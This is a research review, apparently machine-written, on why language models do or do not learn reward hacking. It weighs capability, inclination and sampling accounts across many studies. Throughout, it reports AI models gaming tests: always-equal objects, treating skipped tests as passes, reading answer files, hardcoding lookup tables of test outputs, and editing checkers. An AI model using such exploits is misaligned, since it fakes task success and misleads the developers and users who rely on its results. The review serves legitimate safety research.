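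Lyu and colleagues ran something close to this check on a language model, though for a different purpose. Before planting any patterns, they sampled 174,760 answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found only 19 that matched any of their fourteen exploits. Without planted patterns, three runs against the most easily exploited of their four main judges showed no exploitation in 300 steps. After fine-tuning on data in which 3% to 3.8% of the examples contained one of two exploits, the same model exploited its judge in all six runs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can write a lone curly bracket, but before fine-tuning this one was very unlikely to answer a mathematics question that way.

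Other early evidence suggested that size mattered less than the traffic results implied. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a small reward model, and used a much larger one as the true reward. For both language models, the true reward rose and then fell, peaking at almost the same distance from the starting model. The gap between the small reward model's score and the true reward was also almost the same size. The larger language model wrote better text to begin with and gained less from training, but it didn't exploit the reward more.

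Results from two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and a learned reward model may be unusually easy to exploit. It gives a graded score to any text, so training can drift gradually toward whatever features it overrates. A program that overwrites its own tests, however, earns nothing until it works. If a lack of capability keeps small models from finding some exploits, it should be those that give no reward for partial progress.

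### Three sizes of model and three flawed tests

Beigi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from language models for the capability view. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 3,200 competition programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed, and the set of tests was incomplete. The testing program also had three weaknesses that allowed the exploits Golechha and colleagues described in their system prompt, such as using an object that always compares as equal. The models saw only the problem statement, so they had to find these weaknesses on their own.

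At the end of training, the researchers measured the exploit rate among all outputs. They also asked the model their three questions, about correctness, the tests and the mechanism, for each exploit in a fixed set. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of exploits for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions.

| Parameters | Final exploit rate | Final probe score |
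|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 14 billion | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Beigi and colleagues interpret this as a threshold, since both larger models understood and used the exploits while the smallest did neither. OLMo and Llama 3 models with seven or eight billion parameters gave results similar to Qwen's. Their versions without instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) had exploit rates between 0.45 and 0.50. The result therefore isn't specific to Qwen models and doesn't depend on the large amount of code in their training data.

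#### The order in which the skills appeared

During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's score for judging correctness passed 0.25 near step 27. Its score for predicting what the tests would accept passed that level near step 47, and its score for explaining how to exploit the tests did so near step 103. Sustained exploitation, by the researchers' usual threshold of a quarter of outputs, began near step 164. The average true reward rose to 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the proxy reward rose to 0.86.

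Across 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from before sustained exploitation, the probe score also predicted later exploitation better than the current exploit rate did. Checkpoints with high probe scores that exploited in fewer than 5% of outputs reached 37% twenty steps later, while those with low probe scores that already exploited in 15% to 30% of outputs reached only 25%. If only the current exploit rate mattered, as in the simplest form of the sampling view, the second group should have reached the higher rate.

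All of this concerns frequent exploitation, but a first exploit can come much earlier. In one example that Beigi and colleagues print, the model submits an always-equal object at step 40 and treats the problem as solved, about sixty steps before its score for explaining exploits rose sharply. The model evidently didn't need the ability to explain exploits to produce this one, although it may have needed that ability to use the exploit regularly. Rewards for early, half-understood exploits could also teach the model how exploits work.

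The probes also measure something easier than discovery. The model sees a finished exploit and has to explain how that exploit might pass the tests, so it only needs to recognise a mechanism someone else supplied. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the model could have invented the exploit. A low score is more informative, because a model that can't recognise a working exploit when asked about it would presumably struggle to devise one deliberately.

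#### Removing the skill

Beigi and colleagues tested whether the skills cause exploitation by examining the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. For a given skill, they took the average activations for programs the model had assessed well and subtracted the average for programs it had assessed badly. The difference is a direction, and removing it from the activations should weaken the skill.

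Removing the directions for all three skills together lowered the exploit rate by 26 percentage points. Coding accuracy, measured without flawed tests, fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction for ordinary coding success cut accuracy to 0.44 and reduced exploitation less. These results support the capability view because they suggest that exploitation relies on knowledge separate from general coding skill. But removing the three skill directions also led to fewer partly correct programs that passed the proxy tests, and more programs failed. The directions may represent a broader sense of what the tests accept, which honest programmers also use.

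#### The return to exploitation in 22 steps

In another experiment, the researchers copied the model near step 180, when about 40% of its outputs were exploits, and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps. The exploit rate dropped to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed reward, the model reached sustained exploitation in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

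The steady probe score supports the conclusion that honest training hid a capability without removing it. But the exploit also returned about as fast as the sampling view predicts. The model restarted with an exploit rate, p, of 3%. If takeover time is proportional to 1/p, a 7.5-fold speed-up would require an original rate of about 0.4%. Under the weaker 1/√p relation for large groups, it would require about 0.05%. Qwen3-4B's rate of 0.09% in the run_tests() environment falls between these, so a difference in starting rates could account for the whole speed-up.

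Results were similar when the researchers repaired two of the three weaknesses. Exploitation moved to whichever one remained, which accounted for 85% to 91% of exploits within 60 steps. The model became better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more. Random rewards, by contrast, brought the probe score back down to about 0.15. A model might adapt to the repairs this way if it still occasionally sampled all three exploits, but not if it had merely memorised one winning string.

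### Whether 1.5 billion parameters is below a threshold

Three data points are too few to establish a threshold, and these three lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The exploit rate rose by 40 percentage points between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and by 17 points between 7 and 14 billion, but the first interval covers more than two doublings in size and the second only one. Per doubling, the rate rose by about 18 points in the first interval and 17 in the second. There could still be a sudden jump at an untested size, such as three billion parameters, but the data provide no evidence of one.

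Size may not be the only difference between the models. In their size comparison, Beigi and colleagues give the 7-billion-parameter model a probe score of 0.62, the same score they report for Qwen without instruction tuning. The figures for the 14-billion-parameter model match their main run, which used an instruction-tuned model. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.74, close to the larger model's 0.78. If the size comparison does mix the two kinds of model, much of the apparent gain from 7 to 14 billion parameters comes from tuning. The researchers also list a 32-billion-parameter model among those they trained, but their size comparison stops at 14 billion.

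Every model size had the same training budget, so the smallest model may only have been slower to learn. Its final exploit rate of 8% is far higher than the rate from which Qwen3-4B went on to exploit most problems. But some of those outputs may not be real exploits, because a bad but honest program can meet the researchers' definition of an exploit by luck. Even under random rewards, between 4% and 7% of the larger model's outputs met it. The small model's 8% could therefore be almost entirely noise, or it could be an early stage of learning to exploit most problems. A plot of its exploit rate over time would help to settle this, since a rising curve would mean that the model was learning to exploit when the run ended.

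Evidence from another kind of task suggests that smaller models also over-optimise, but later in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write stories that a language-model judge preferred, and used a separate, larger judge to rate the stories' quality. With judges that reason before deciding, quality peaked near step 130 for the eight-billion-parameter model and then declined. It peaked near step 320 for the four-billion-parameter model, and only near the end of a window of about 460 steps for the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. A comparison of all four at step 200 would show over-optimisation only in the largest model, which might be mistaken for a threshold. However, models can learn to please a judge gradually, so these runs don't show whether a small model would eventually find an exploit that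 earns no reward until it is complete.

### When smooth growth looks sudden

Researchers have argued for several years about abilities that appear suddenly as language models grow, mostly without discussing reward hacking. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance typically stays close to random guessing until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance.

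Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the choice of measurement often creates the jump. Suppose that an answer consists of L tokens, that all of them must be right, and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

accuracy ≈ p^L

If an answer has five tokens and all of them must be correct, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.95 raises accuracy from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement on individual tokens therefore looks like a sudden new ability. GPT-3 models showed this pattern in arithmetic. Their accuracy rose abruptly with size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. On a test with more problems, even the small models did better than chance, which a shorter test had been too coarse to detect.

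A cut-off score can also make a gradual change look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form, in which a model of scale s has a continuous score Z and a benchmark reports only the probability that Z exceeds a fixed value. That probability can jump even when Z changes smoothly with s.

Both columns in Beigi and colleagues' results table use cut-offs of this kind. An exploit must have a proxy reward above one limit and a true reward below another. The probe score requires good answers to all three questions. If the answers were independent, which they aren't quite, a model that answered each question well 46% of the time would score just 0.10. A fairer comparison between model sizes would use the average gap between proxy and true reward, or the separate grades for each question.

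This criticism only partly applies to exploits, because the cut-off is part of the training as well as the measurement. Suppose that an exploit needs five independent steps and that a model gets each one right 20% of the time. The model then completes the exploit in 0.03% of rollouts. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time completes it in 1%, or 32 times as often. In Qwen3-4B, an exploit that started at a rate of 0.09% took over in 90 training steps. Judging by that result, the exploit would need about 250 training steps to take over in the first model and fewer than 30 in the second. A run of 200 training steps would therefore end with no takeover in the first model and near-total exploitation in the second. Smooth growth in the underlying skill can thus produce a real difference in what the models learn.

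All of this is consistent with the sampling view, since better skills raise p. A strict capability threshold would require more, namely a model size below which no practical amount of training produces the exploit.

#### Thresholds that survive better measurement

Some jumps in ability remain when researchers switch to continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's error in predicting its original training text fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

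*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits reward hacking rather well. Most studies of scale train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some networks succeeding and others failing almost completely. The share that succeeded grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network at each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

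The longer sums required a minimum network size. Networks with only one layer never managed them, however wide they were. Successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers, but most runs at that size still failed, and success became typical only in larger networks. A researcher who did one run per size would therefore have placed the minimum too high.

Their experiment with pretrained language models shows that more training examples can make up for a model's small size. They reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions, 80 times with different random settings. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others scored near zero, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B learned the format every time. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 runs of the smaller model learned the format too.

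Beigi and colleagues report a single exploit rate for each model size, so their result for 1.5 billion parameters could be due to chance. The ten Qwen3-4B runs on easier problems split six to four, which suggests that chance affects whether a model finds exploits. Ten runs at each size would test for a threshold much better than one run at each of ten sizes.

### A threshold for each exploit

More recent comparisons of model sizes make a single threshold for reward hacking look unlikely. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to move around small grids drawn in text. In one grid, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a circuit, but the environment gives a proxy reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so the boat can collect the reward repeatedly by stepping on and off a single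 tile.

Models of every size learned to do this. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the proxy reward settled near 22 while the true reward ended near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50. In a second grid, a short route crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Models of every size also learned to take this shortcut, although one of the three runs at 7 billion parameters stalled. The gap between the two rewards was smaller at 14 billion parameters but did not disappear.

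Before training, all four models did badly on both rewards, with no such gap, so the training had produced the exploit. Çağatan and Zhao stress that the models found the back-and-forth move at once and never sampled a full lap. In this grid the exploit is easier to find than the honest solution, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters is easily large enough to find it. A model of that size was apparently too small, or learned too slowly, to exploit the flawed tests of Beigi and colleagues. Both sets of models come from the Qwen2.5 generation, so the difficulty of the exploit probably accounts for much of the difference.

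*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varies that difficulty directly, though without any training. Five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file with the solution. The researchers left the file in plain view at the easiest of six levels, and encrypted it and buried it among many folders at the hardest. The models exploited the file less often as it became harder to get at. Two of them read it in all 30 of their games at the easiest level and in none at any higher level. So a model can have a sharp threshold for one kind of exploit within a single environment. The result doesn't show whether those two models couldn't find the hidden file or just didn't look for it.

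Above the range where a threshold might lie, size makes less difference in some settings. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5 models answered medical questions and a weak language model checked the answers against a list of criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose by about 25 percentage points during training, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Under one training method in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation fell as model size increased. Such results support the decision in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) not to infer any general effect of scale from the exploit rates of different models.

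The evidence for a lack of capability is therefore strongest for exploits with several steps that earn no reward until every step works, and even there it rests mainly on one small model in one comparison. The evidence is weak for exploits that consist of a fixed phrase or a repeated move, which small models carry out easily once they have sampled them. Qwen3-4B's success with run_tests() falls between these two cases, and the model's size is in the range between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that Beigi and colleagues did not test.

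Capability also fails to explain why models that understand an exploit equally well use it to different degrees. Among the models that Beigi and colleagues compared in tuned and untuned versions, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with eight billion parameters had the highest probe score, 0.82, but its exploit rate of 48% was the lowest of the instruction-tuned models. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower probe score but exploited in 65% of its outputs.

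## The view that models able to exploit are often not inclined to

Beigi and colleagues suggest that safety behaviour partly suppressed exploitation in the Llama 3 model that understood exploits best. If this is common, a small model may finish training without exploiting because it rarely tries, even though its attempts would often succeed. Making the model more capable or describing an exploit it already knew how to carry out would then do little to increase exploitation.

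The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) takes a similar view of an experiment in which models trained on increasingly exploitable environments went on to rewrite their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of attempts. The review attributes the low rate to models rarely extending what they have learned to such behaviour, rather than to a lack of capability, though a low rate alone is consistent with either explanation. It concludes that the main uncertainty is whether models would behave this way under natural conditions.

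### Asking a model to exploit

Running a model with and without a request to look for exploits, as EleutherAI did, is a simple way to separate ability from inclination.

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin provide a basis for this view in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, they propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and a request is the easiest way to get a language model to try. They also treat the prompt as a background condition rather than part of the model. On this account, a model that exploits reliably on request has the ability even when nobody asks.

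Let i be the probability that a rollout attempts an exploit, and c the probability that an attempt succeeds. Leaving aside exploits that happen by accident,

exploit rate = i × c

An exploit rate of 0.09%, where Qwen3-4B started in the run_tests() environment, could come from a model that attempts the exploit in 0.1% of rollouts and succeeds 90% of the time, or from one that attempts it in 90% of rollouts and succeeds 0.1% of the time. If a request made the model attempt the exploit in every rollout, the rate would rise to 90% in the first case but only 0.1% in the second.

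Another way to isolate inclination is to make the task so easy that ability hardly matters. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, did this for tendencies such as risk aversion, using easy multiple-choice questions on which a model's errors would come mostly from a bias. Propensity and capability together predicted task success better than either alone. For reward exploits, the equivalent is a flaw that the prompt reveals and that takes one line of code to use. Then c is close to 1, and the rate at which the model exploits the flaw without being asked is close to i.

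### EleutherAI's exploit library

EleutherAI's *Djinn* (2025), the software behind its coding problems, can test models with or without a request to exploit. One release contains 741 Python problems across 26 types of exploit. Each problem has a secure checker and a deliberately flawed one, which should accept correct solutions and the intended exploit but reject other types of exploit. A program that passes the flawed checker and fails the secure one is therefore probably an exploit. By default, the software discards problems that a fairly weak language model can solve, leaving those that are hard to solve honestly.

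In one of the flaws EleutherAI describes, the checker counts a skipped test as a pass, so the code can skip every test. In another, the checker writes the expected outputs to a file that the code can read. The problem descriptions also contain hints, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the exploit. A model therefore has information about the flaw even when it is not asked to exploit it, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for a low exploit rate.

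EleutherAI chose Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters for its reinforcement learning runs because they were fairly strong at coding and fit its available computing power. It let the models make either a single attempt or several, with feedback on the first. It also varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings. None of this got the models to exploit often without being asked to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward, even though the gap also included honest programs with bugs.

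The prompted runs are some of the best evidence that models able to exploit are often not inclined to. Asking the models to exploit changed whether they learned to do it, and nobody had to show them a working exploit first. EleutherAI set these runs aside because developers would be unlikely to train a coding model with such a prompt.

#### Training on 13 exploits and testing on 13 others

EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, going through the examples ten times, and tested them on 13 types not in the training data. Two of the models were Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

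When the prompt asked for exploits, both models succeeded on about 35% of the new ones. Without the request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. If the request made the models attempt an exploit in every rollout and changed nothing else, inclination (i) is the rate without the request divided by the rate with it. That gives about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B and less than 0.15 for Qwen3-32B, so models with similar ability would differ at least fivefold in inclination.

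The Qwen model had trained on hundreds of exploits, which improved its success on new types, but the improvement was significant only when the prompt asked for exploits. It apparently learned how to exploit without learning to do so by default. Fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. One exception was an exploit that uses a standard Python testing tool to replace the checker's comparison functions. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning.

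EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's inclination to exploit changes slowly, and that this also explains why the reinforcement learning failed. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model tested, failed to find many types of exploit, and its honest programs often mishandled unusual inputs. Those programs did well against a checker whose only flaw was having too few tests, so the model could seem good at exploiting the checker.

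### When ability stays the same and the rate changes

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* provides further evidence that inclination matters, although from large models. In Wordle and two other puzzles, the five models it tested could cheat by reading the solution file or using a bug in the game's source code. All five exploited less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly banned exploits, but even the ban didn't stop it entirely. The prompts didn't make the file harder to read or the bug harder to use, so ability can't easily explain the drop.

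Most of the models also exploited more as the puzzles became harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. Opening the solution file takes the same commands however hard the puzzle is, so a model's inclination to exploit apparently depends on how well honest play is going. More pressure to win made little difference, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even exploited less when the prompt raised the stakes.

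In another experiment, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. They often took several games to find and use the solution file, but almost always used it again after that. So they seem to have used it rarely in early games partly because they hadn't found it, and a ban or a request wouldn't isolate that cause.

### Doubts about a disinclined Qwen

Asking a model to look for exploits also tells it that there is probably one to find. Qwen3-32B may have failed to exploit without being asked because it read the hints as ordinary specifications and didn't notice a flaw. If so, comparing its exploit rates with and without the request measures whether it notices the flaw as well as whether it is inclined to use it. A prompt that described the flaw without asking the model to use it would help separate the two. If that prompt raised the exploit rate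 as much as the request does, then not noticing the flaw was the main reason the model hadn't exploited it.

The fine-tuning evidence also comes from a larger model than the ones that failed in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B had the ability to exploit and Qwen3-4B mostly lacked it, which leaves the 8B and 14B models somewhere in between. EleutherAI's later measurements for *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* suggest that the 8B model was rather weak at exploiting. Even when the prompt described the flawed checker and asked for an exploit, the standard Qwen3-8B exploited in only 0.9% of samples and solved 15.3% honestly. After training on synthetic documents about exploits, its exploit rate was still only 2.1%.

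Most of these exploits were of the same three types before and after the documents: making every comparison come out true, returning an error code that the checker wrongly counts as success, and supplying a validation function that approves everything. The documents described other types, but the model didn't adopt them. If the earlier runs started from similar rates, a lack of ability was probably part of the problem.

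Even 0.9% is hard to interpret, because a model may ignore a request. If Qwen3-8B attempted an exploit in every sample that it didn't solve honestly, about 1% of its attempts succeeded. If it attempted one in only 5% of samples, about 18% of its attempts succeeded.

Qwen3 models also exploit readily in other environments. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Qwen3-4B exploited a simple loophole at a rate of 79.0% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-8B did so at 75.2%. In a training run by ceselder, described in *Qwen3-14B reward hacking sampler checkpoints*, the model was changing the tests in 61% of rollouts by step 45. That run was designed to induce exploitation, so it is weak evidence about unaided discovery. Still, Qwen3 models of both sizes that EleutherAI trained can become frequent exploiters, so any disinclination they have must depend on the task.

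The contrast between the two families also varies across experiments. In the full set of games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Qwen3.6-Plus had an average exploit rate of 22.7% across four kinds of exploit, compared with 13.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS also failed to exploit in an experiment that first trained it on synthetic documents. When EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits in a later study, the model at first exploited only about 0.03% of the time without being asked to, but the rate rose to 6.6% by checkpoint 44 and 61% by checkpoint 228. GPT-OSS-20B may differ from Qwen in how easily training changes its inclination to exploit.

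### Whether inclination is only a sampling probability

A defender of the sampling view can accept all of this. Inclination, i, is the probability of attempting an exploit, and multiplying it by the chance of success gives p, the exploit rate used in the earlier calculations. Asking a model to exploit raises i and therefore p, so EleutherAI's prompted runs started with a higher exploit rate. Prime Intellect predicted a keyword's takeover from its baseline frequency without needing to know why the keyword was rare.

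A formula from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. They assume that a model succeeds when its propensity, θ, falls within a band from l to u, because too little or too much can both cause failure. Before a correction for narrow bands, the formula is

chance of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets its steepness, and A is a scaling factor. If too much of the propensity never lowers the score, u is effectively infinite and the last factor becomes 1, leaving the standard formula for a capability. This happens when an exploit always satisfies the reward, because a stronger inclination to exploit can only raise the score. The score alone then can't show whether a model has become more able or more willing to exploit.

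EleutherAI's later runs also fit the sampling view. Reinforcement learning led *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* to exploit almost all the time within tens of steps when many of the training problems allowed its three favoured exploits. Exploitation didn't increase rapidly when those problems were mixed in with many others. The starting model was the same, so its general inclination to exploit can't explain the difference. The original collection spread its problems over 26 types of exploit, and most solutions to one type earn no reward on another, which may have limited exploitation in the first Qwen runs too.

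But two models with the same p can respond to training in opposite ways. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability h. The average reward is then i × c + (1 − i) × h. If a single parameter sets i through the softmax rule used earlier, and training follows the average reward without GRPO's division by the standard deviation,

push toward attempting exploits = i(1 − i)(c − h)

Training makes exploit attempts more common only if they succeed more often than honest work. Suppose honest work succeeds 20% of the time for the two models with an exploit rate of 0.09%. The able but disinclined model succeeds in 90% of its exploit attempts, so training makes them more common. The eager but incompetent model succeeds in only 0.1% of its attempts, so training makes them less common unless its skill improves first. If honest work never succeeded, training would push both models toward exploiting.

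If a model is able to exploit but disinclined, exploits may take over late in training, because its rare attempts usually earn reward. A model that succeeds just as rarely because it has little ability may abandon exploits altogether. An experiment could test this by giving the same training to models that have the same exploit rate without a request, p, but widely different rates with one. If only p matters, exploits should take over at about the same time in each model.

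Unlike an ordinary sampling probability, a single inclination i might also apply to many exploits at once. If exploit type j succeeds with probability c_j when attempted, its overall rate is i × c_j, and reinforcing any one type raises i for all of them. Reinforcing an easy exploit could then lead a model to try harder ones that it would otherwise almost never sample. GPT-OSS-20B's 25% success on unfamiliar exploit types suggests that something like this happened, while Qwen3-32B showed much less of it.

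A model's inclination to exploit, i, can vary from one kind of exploit to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 exploited bugs in the games' code at similar rates, 44% and 40%. But GPT-OSS-120B never read its opponent's hidden instructions, while Kimi K2.5 did so in 31.4% of trials. More generally, a model's tendency to exploit in one setting didn't predict its tendency in another.

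A model's weak inclination to exploit may not last once exploits earn rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested whether character training, which aims to give a model stable rules or values, could protect GPT-OSS-20B from learning to exploit. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on exploitable coding environments from Yudelson and Ivanov, and the model still exploited new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. GPT-OSS-20B may be easier to change in this way than Qwen, so repeating the experiment on a Qwen3 model of similar ability would show whether a stronger initial reluctance survives the same rewards.

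## Whether more capable models exploit more or less

If small models rarely exploit because they lack the ability, exploitation should rise with capability. Beigi and colleagues found such a rise between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but other studies from 2026 had mixed results. In one, stronger coding agents did better than weaker ones on hidden tests after all of them had passed the visible tests. In another, larger models exploited a flawed reward less. A third found that, of two models of the same size, the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited 23 times as often. Much of the conflict arises because the studies define exploits differently.

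### Programs that pass only the visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might need both in one query. The specification already requires these combinations, so a correct program should pass both sets. The measure of reward hacking is

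gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The researchers had each agent repeatedly revise its program, using the visible tests as a guide, without training any models. All the models ended with close to full marks on those tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tended to have smaller gaps. One exception was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, which had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

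When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly the share of hidden tests that the program fails. Suppose two agents both pass 98% of the visible tests, but one passes 90% of the hidden tests and the other passes 60%. Their gaps would be 8 and 38 points even if both wrote the best program they could. So the trend may mostly mean that stronger models write better software.

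The programs support this reading. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its separately written features couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. They found few deliberate exploits overall, and weaker models mainly produced more programs whose features didn't work together.

The most blatant exploit came from a strong agent, OpenAI's Codex, which was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure favoured the program with the higher visible score.

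In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents hard programming-contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read or edit them. They then checked by hand the programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. On 145 problems with clear answers, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 produced six such programs. Only one was a clear exploit, two were honest attempts, and three used heuristics, such as solving small inputs properly and printing a fixed answer for large ones.

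### Larger models and a reward for refusing

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* trained four sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images as well as text. The model had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. After training, a much larger model judged which responses were exploits, such as refusals of harmless questions or invented details about the image. The exploit rate is the share of all responses it judged to be exploits.

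| Parameters | Exploit rate, form-only reward | Exploit rate, reward with keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Models of every size can write a refusal, so a lack of ability can't explain this pattern. Larger models may exploit less partly because they more often earn the reward by answering correctly, and so gain less from a shortcut. But that should matter mainly for the reward with keywords, because the form-only reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. The exploit rate fell by similar proportions under both rewards, 57% and 53%, so something else probably contributed. Larger models may have changed less during training, or the judge may have been more lenient toward better-written answers.

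The judge's label could also cover ordinary mistakes, since a weak model may describe things that aren't in an image even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. To check, the researchers looked at responses that earned more reward than the starting model's response to the same question. For the smallest and largest models, exploits were more common among these than among all responses, which suggests that training favoured them. The largest model had a lower exploit rate, but the judge still rated 54.9% of its responses under the form-only reward worse than the starting model's.

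The effect of size also depended on the training method. In a more extreme test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and every other response earned −1. With GRPO, exploit rates stayed between 48% and 53% for models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, they fell from 67.2% to 45.5%. With RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, they stayed at 67% to 68%.

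### Two models with the same pretraining

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides a better measure of deliberate exploitation. Thaman gave 13 models a command line and multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. A classifier searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including reading answers from nearby files, changing the checker and faking the output of a skipped step. A run counts as exploitation if it contains at least one exploit, even when the final answer is right, but an honest attempt that fails does not.

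In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log. It listed the folder, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions hadn't mentioned, and copied them. This took two commands, while doing the task honestly takes about eight. Most exploits were probably deliberate, because models with visible reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of theirs. The classifier was fairly reliable. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed about three, in which the model had listed a folder but not used what it found.

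The main comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four types of job.

The models are the same size and don't differ much in how often they need an exploit. R1-Zero failed 18.8% of its tasks. Even if it would also have failed every task on which it used an exploit, it would have failed at most 32.7% by working honestly. V3 would have failed at least 21.6%. The difference in need therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in the gap between their exploit rates, leaving a factor of about 15 for differences in how often the models find exploits and how willing they are to use them.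 The benchmark can't separate finding from willingness because its tasks never include an instruction to exploit. Thaman also cautions that reinforcement learning wasn't the only difference in the models' later training.

### Need, ability and willingness

The previous formula for the exploit rate multiplied inclination by ability. Comparing models of different strengths requires another factor, because a model that can do the task has less need of an exploit. For a model that tries honest work first,

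exploit rate = n × a × w

The exploit rate depends on how often honest work fails, how often the model then finds a working exploit, and how often it uses the exploit it has found. As models improve, honest work fails less often, but the models find working exploits more often when it does fail. The exploit rate can therefore rise or fall even if models remain equally likely to use an exploit they have found.

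Suppose that a model with skill s solves a task honestly with probability s. An exploit takes k steps, and the model gets each one right with the same probability. It uses half of the exploits it finds. Then

exploit rate = (1 − s) × s^k × ½

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives k(1 − s) = s, so the rate peaks at s = k/(k + 1). So a one-step exploit is most common in a model that solves half of its tasks, and a five-step exploit in one that solves five-sixths.

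| Chance of solving the task honestly | Rate of a one-step exploit | Rate of a five-step exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.0% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% |
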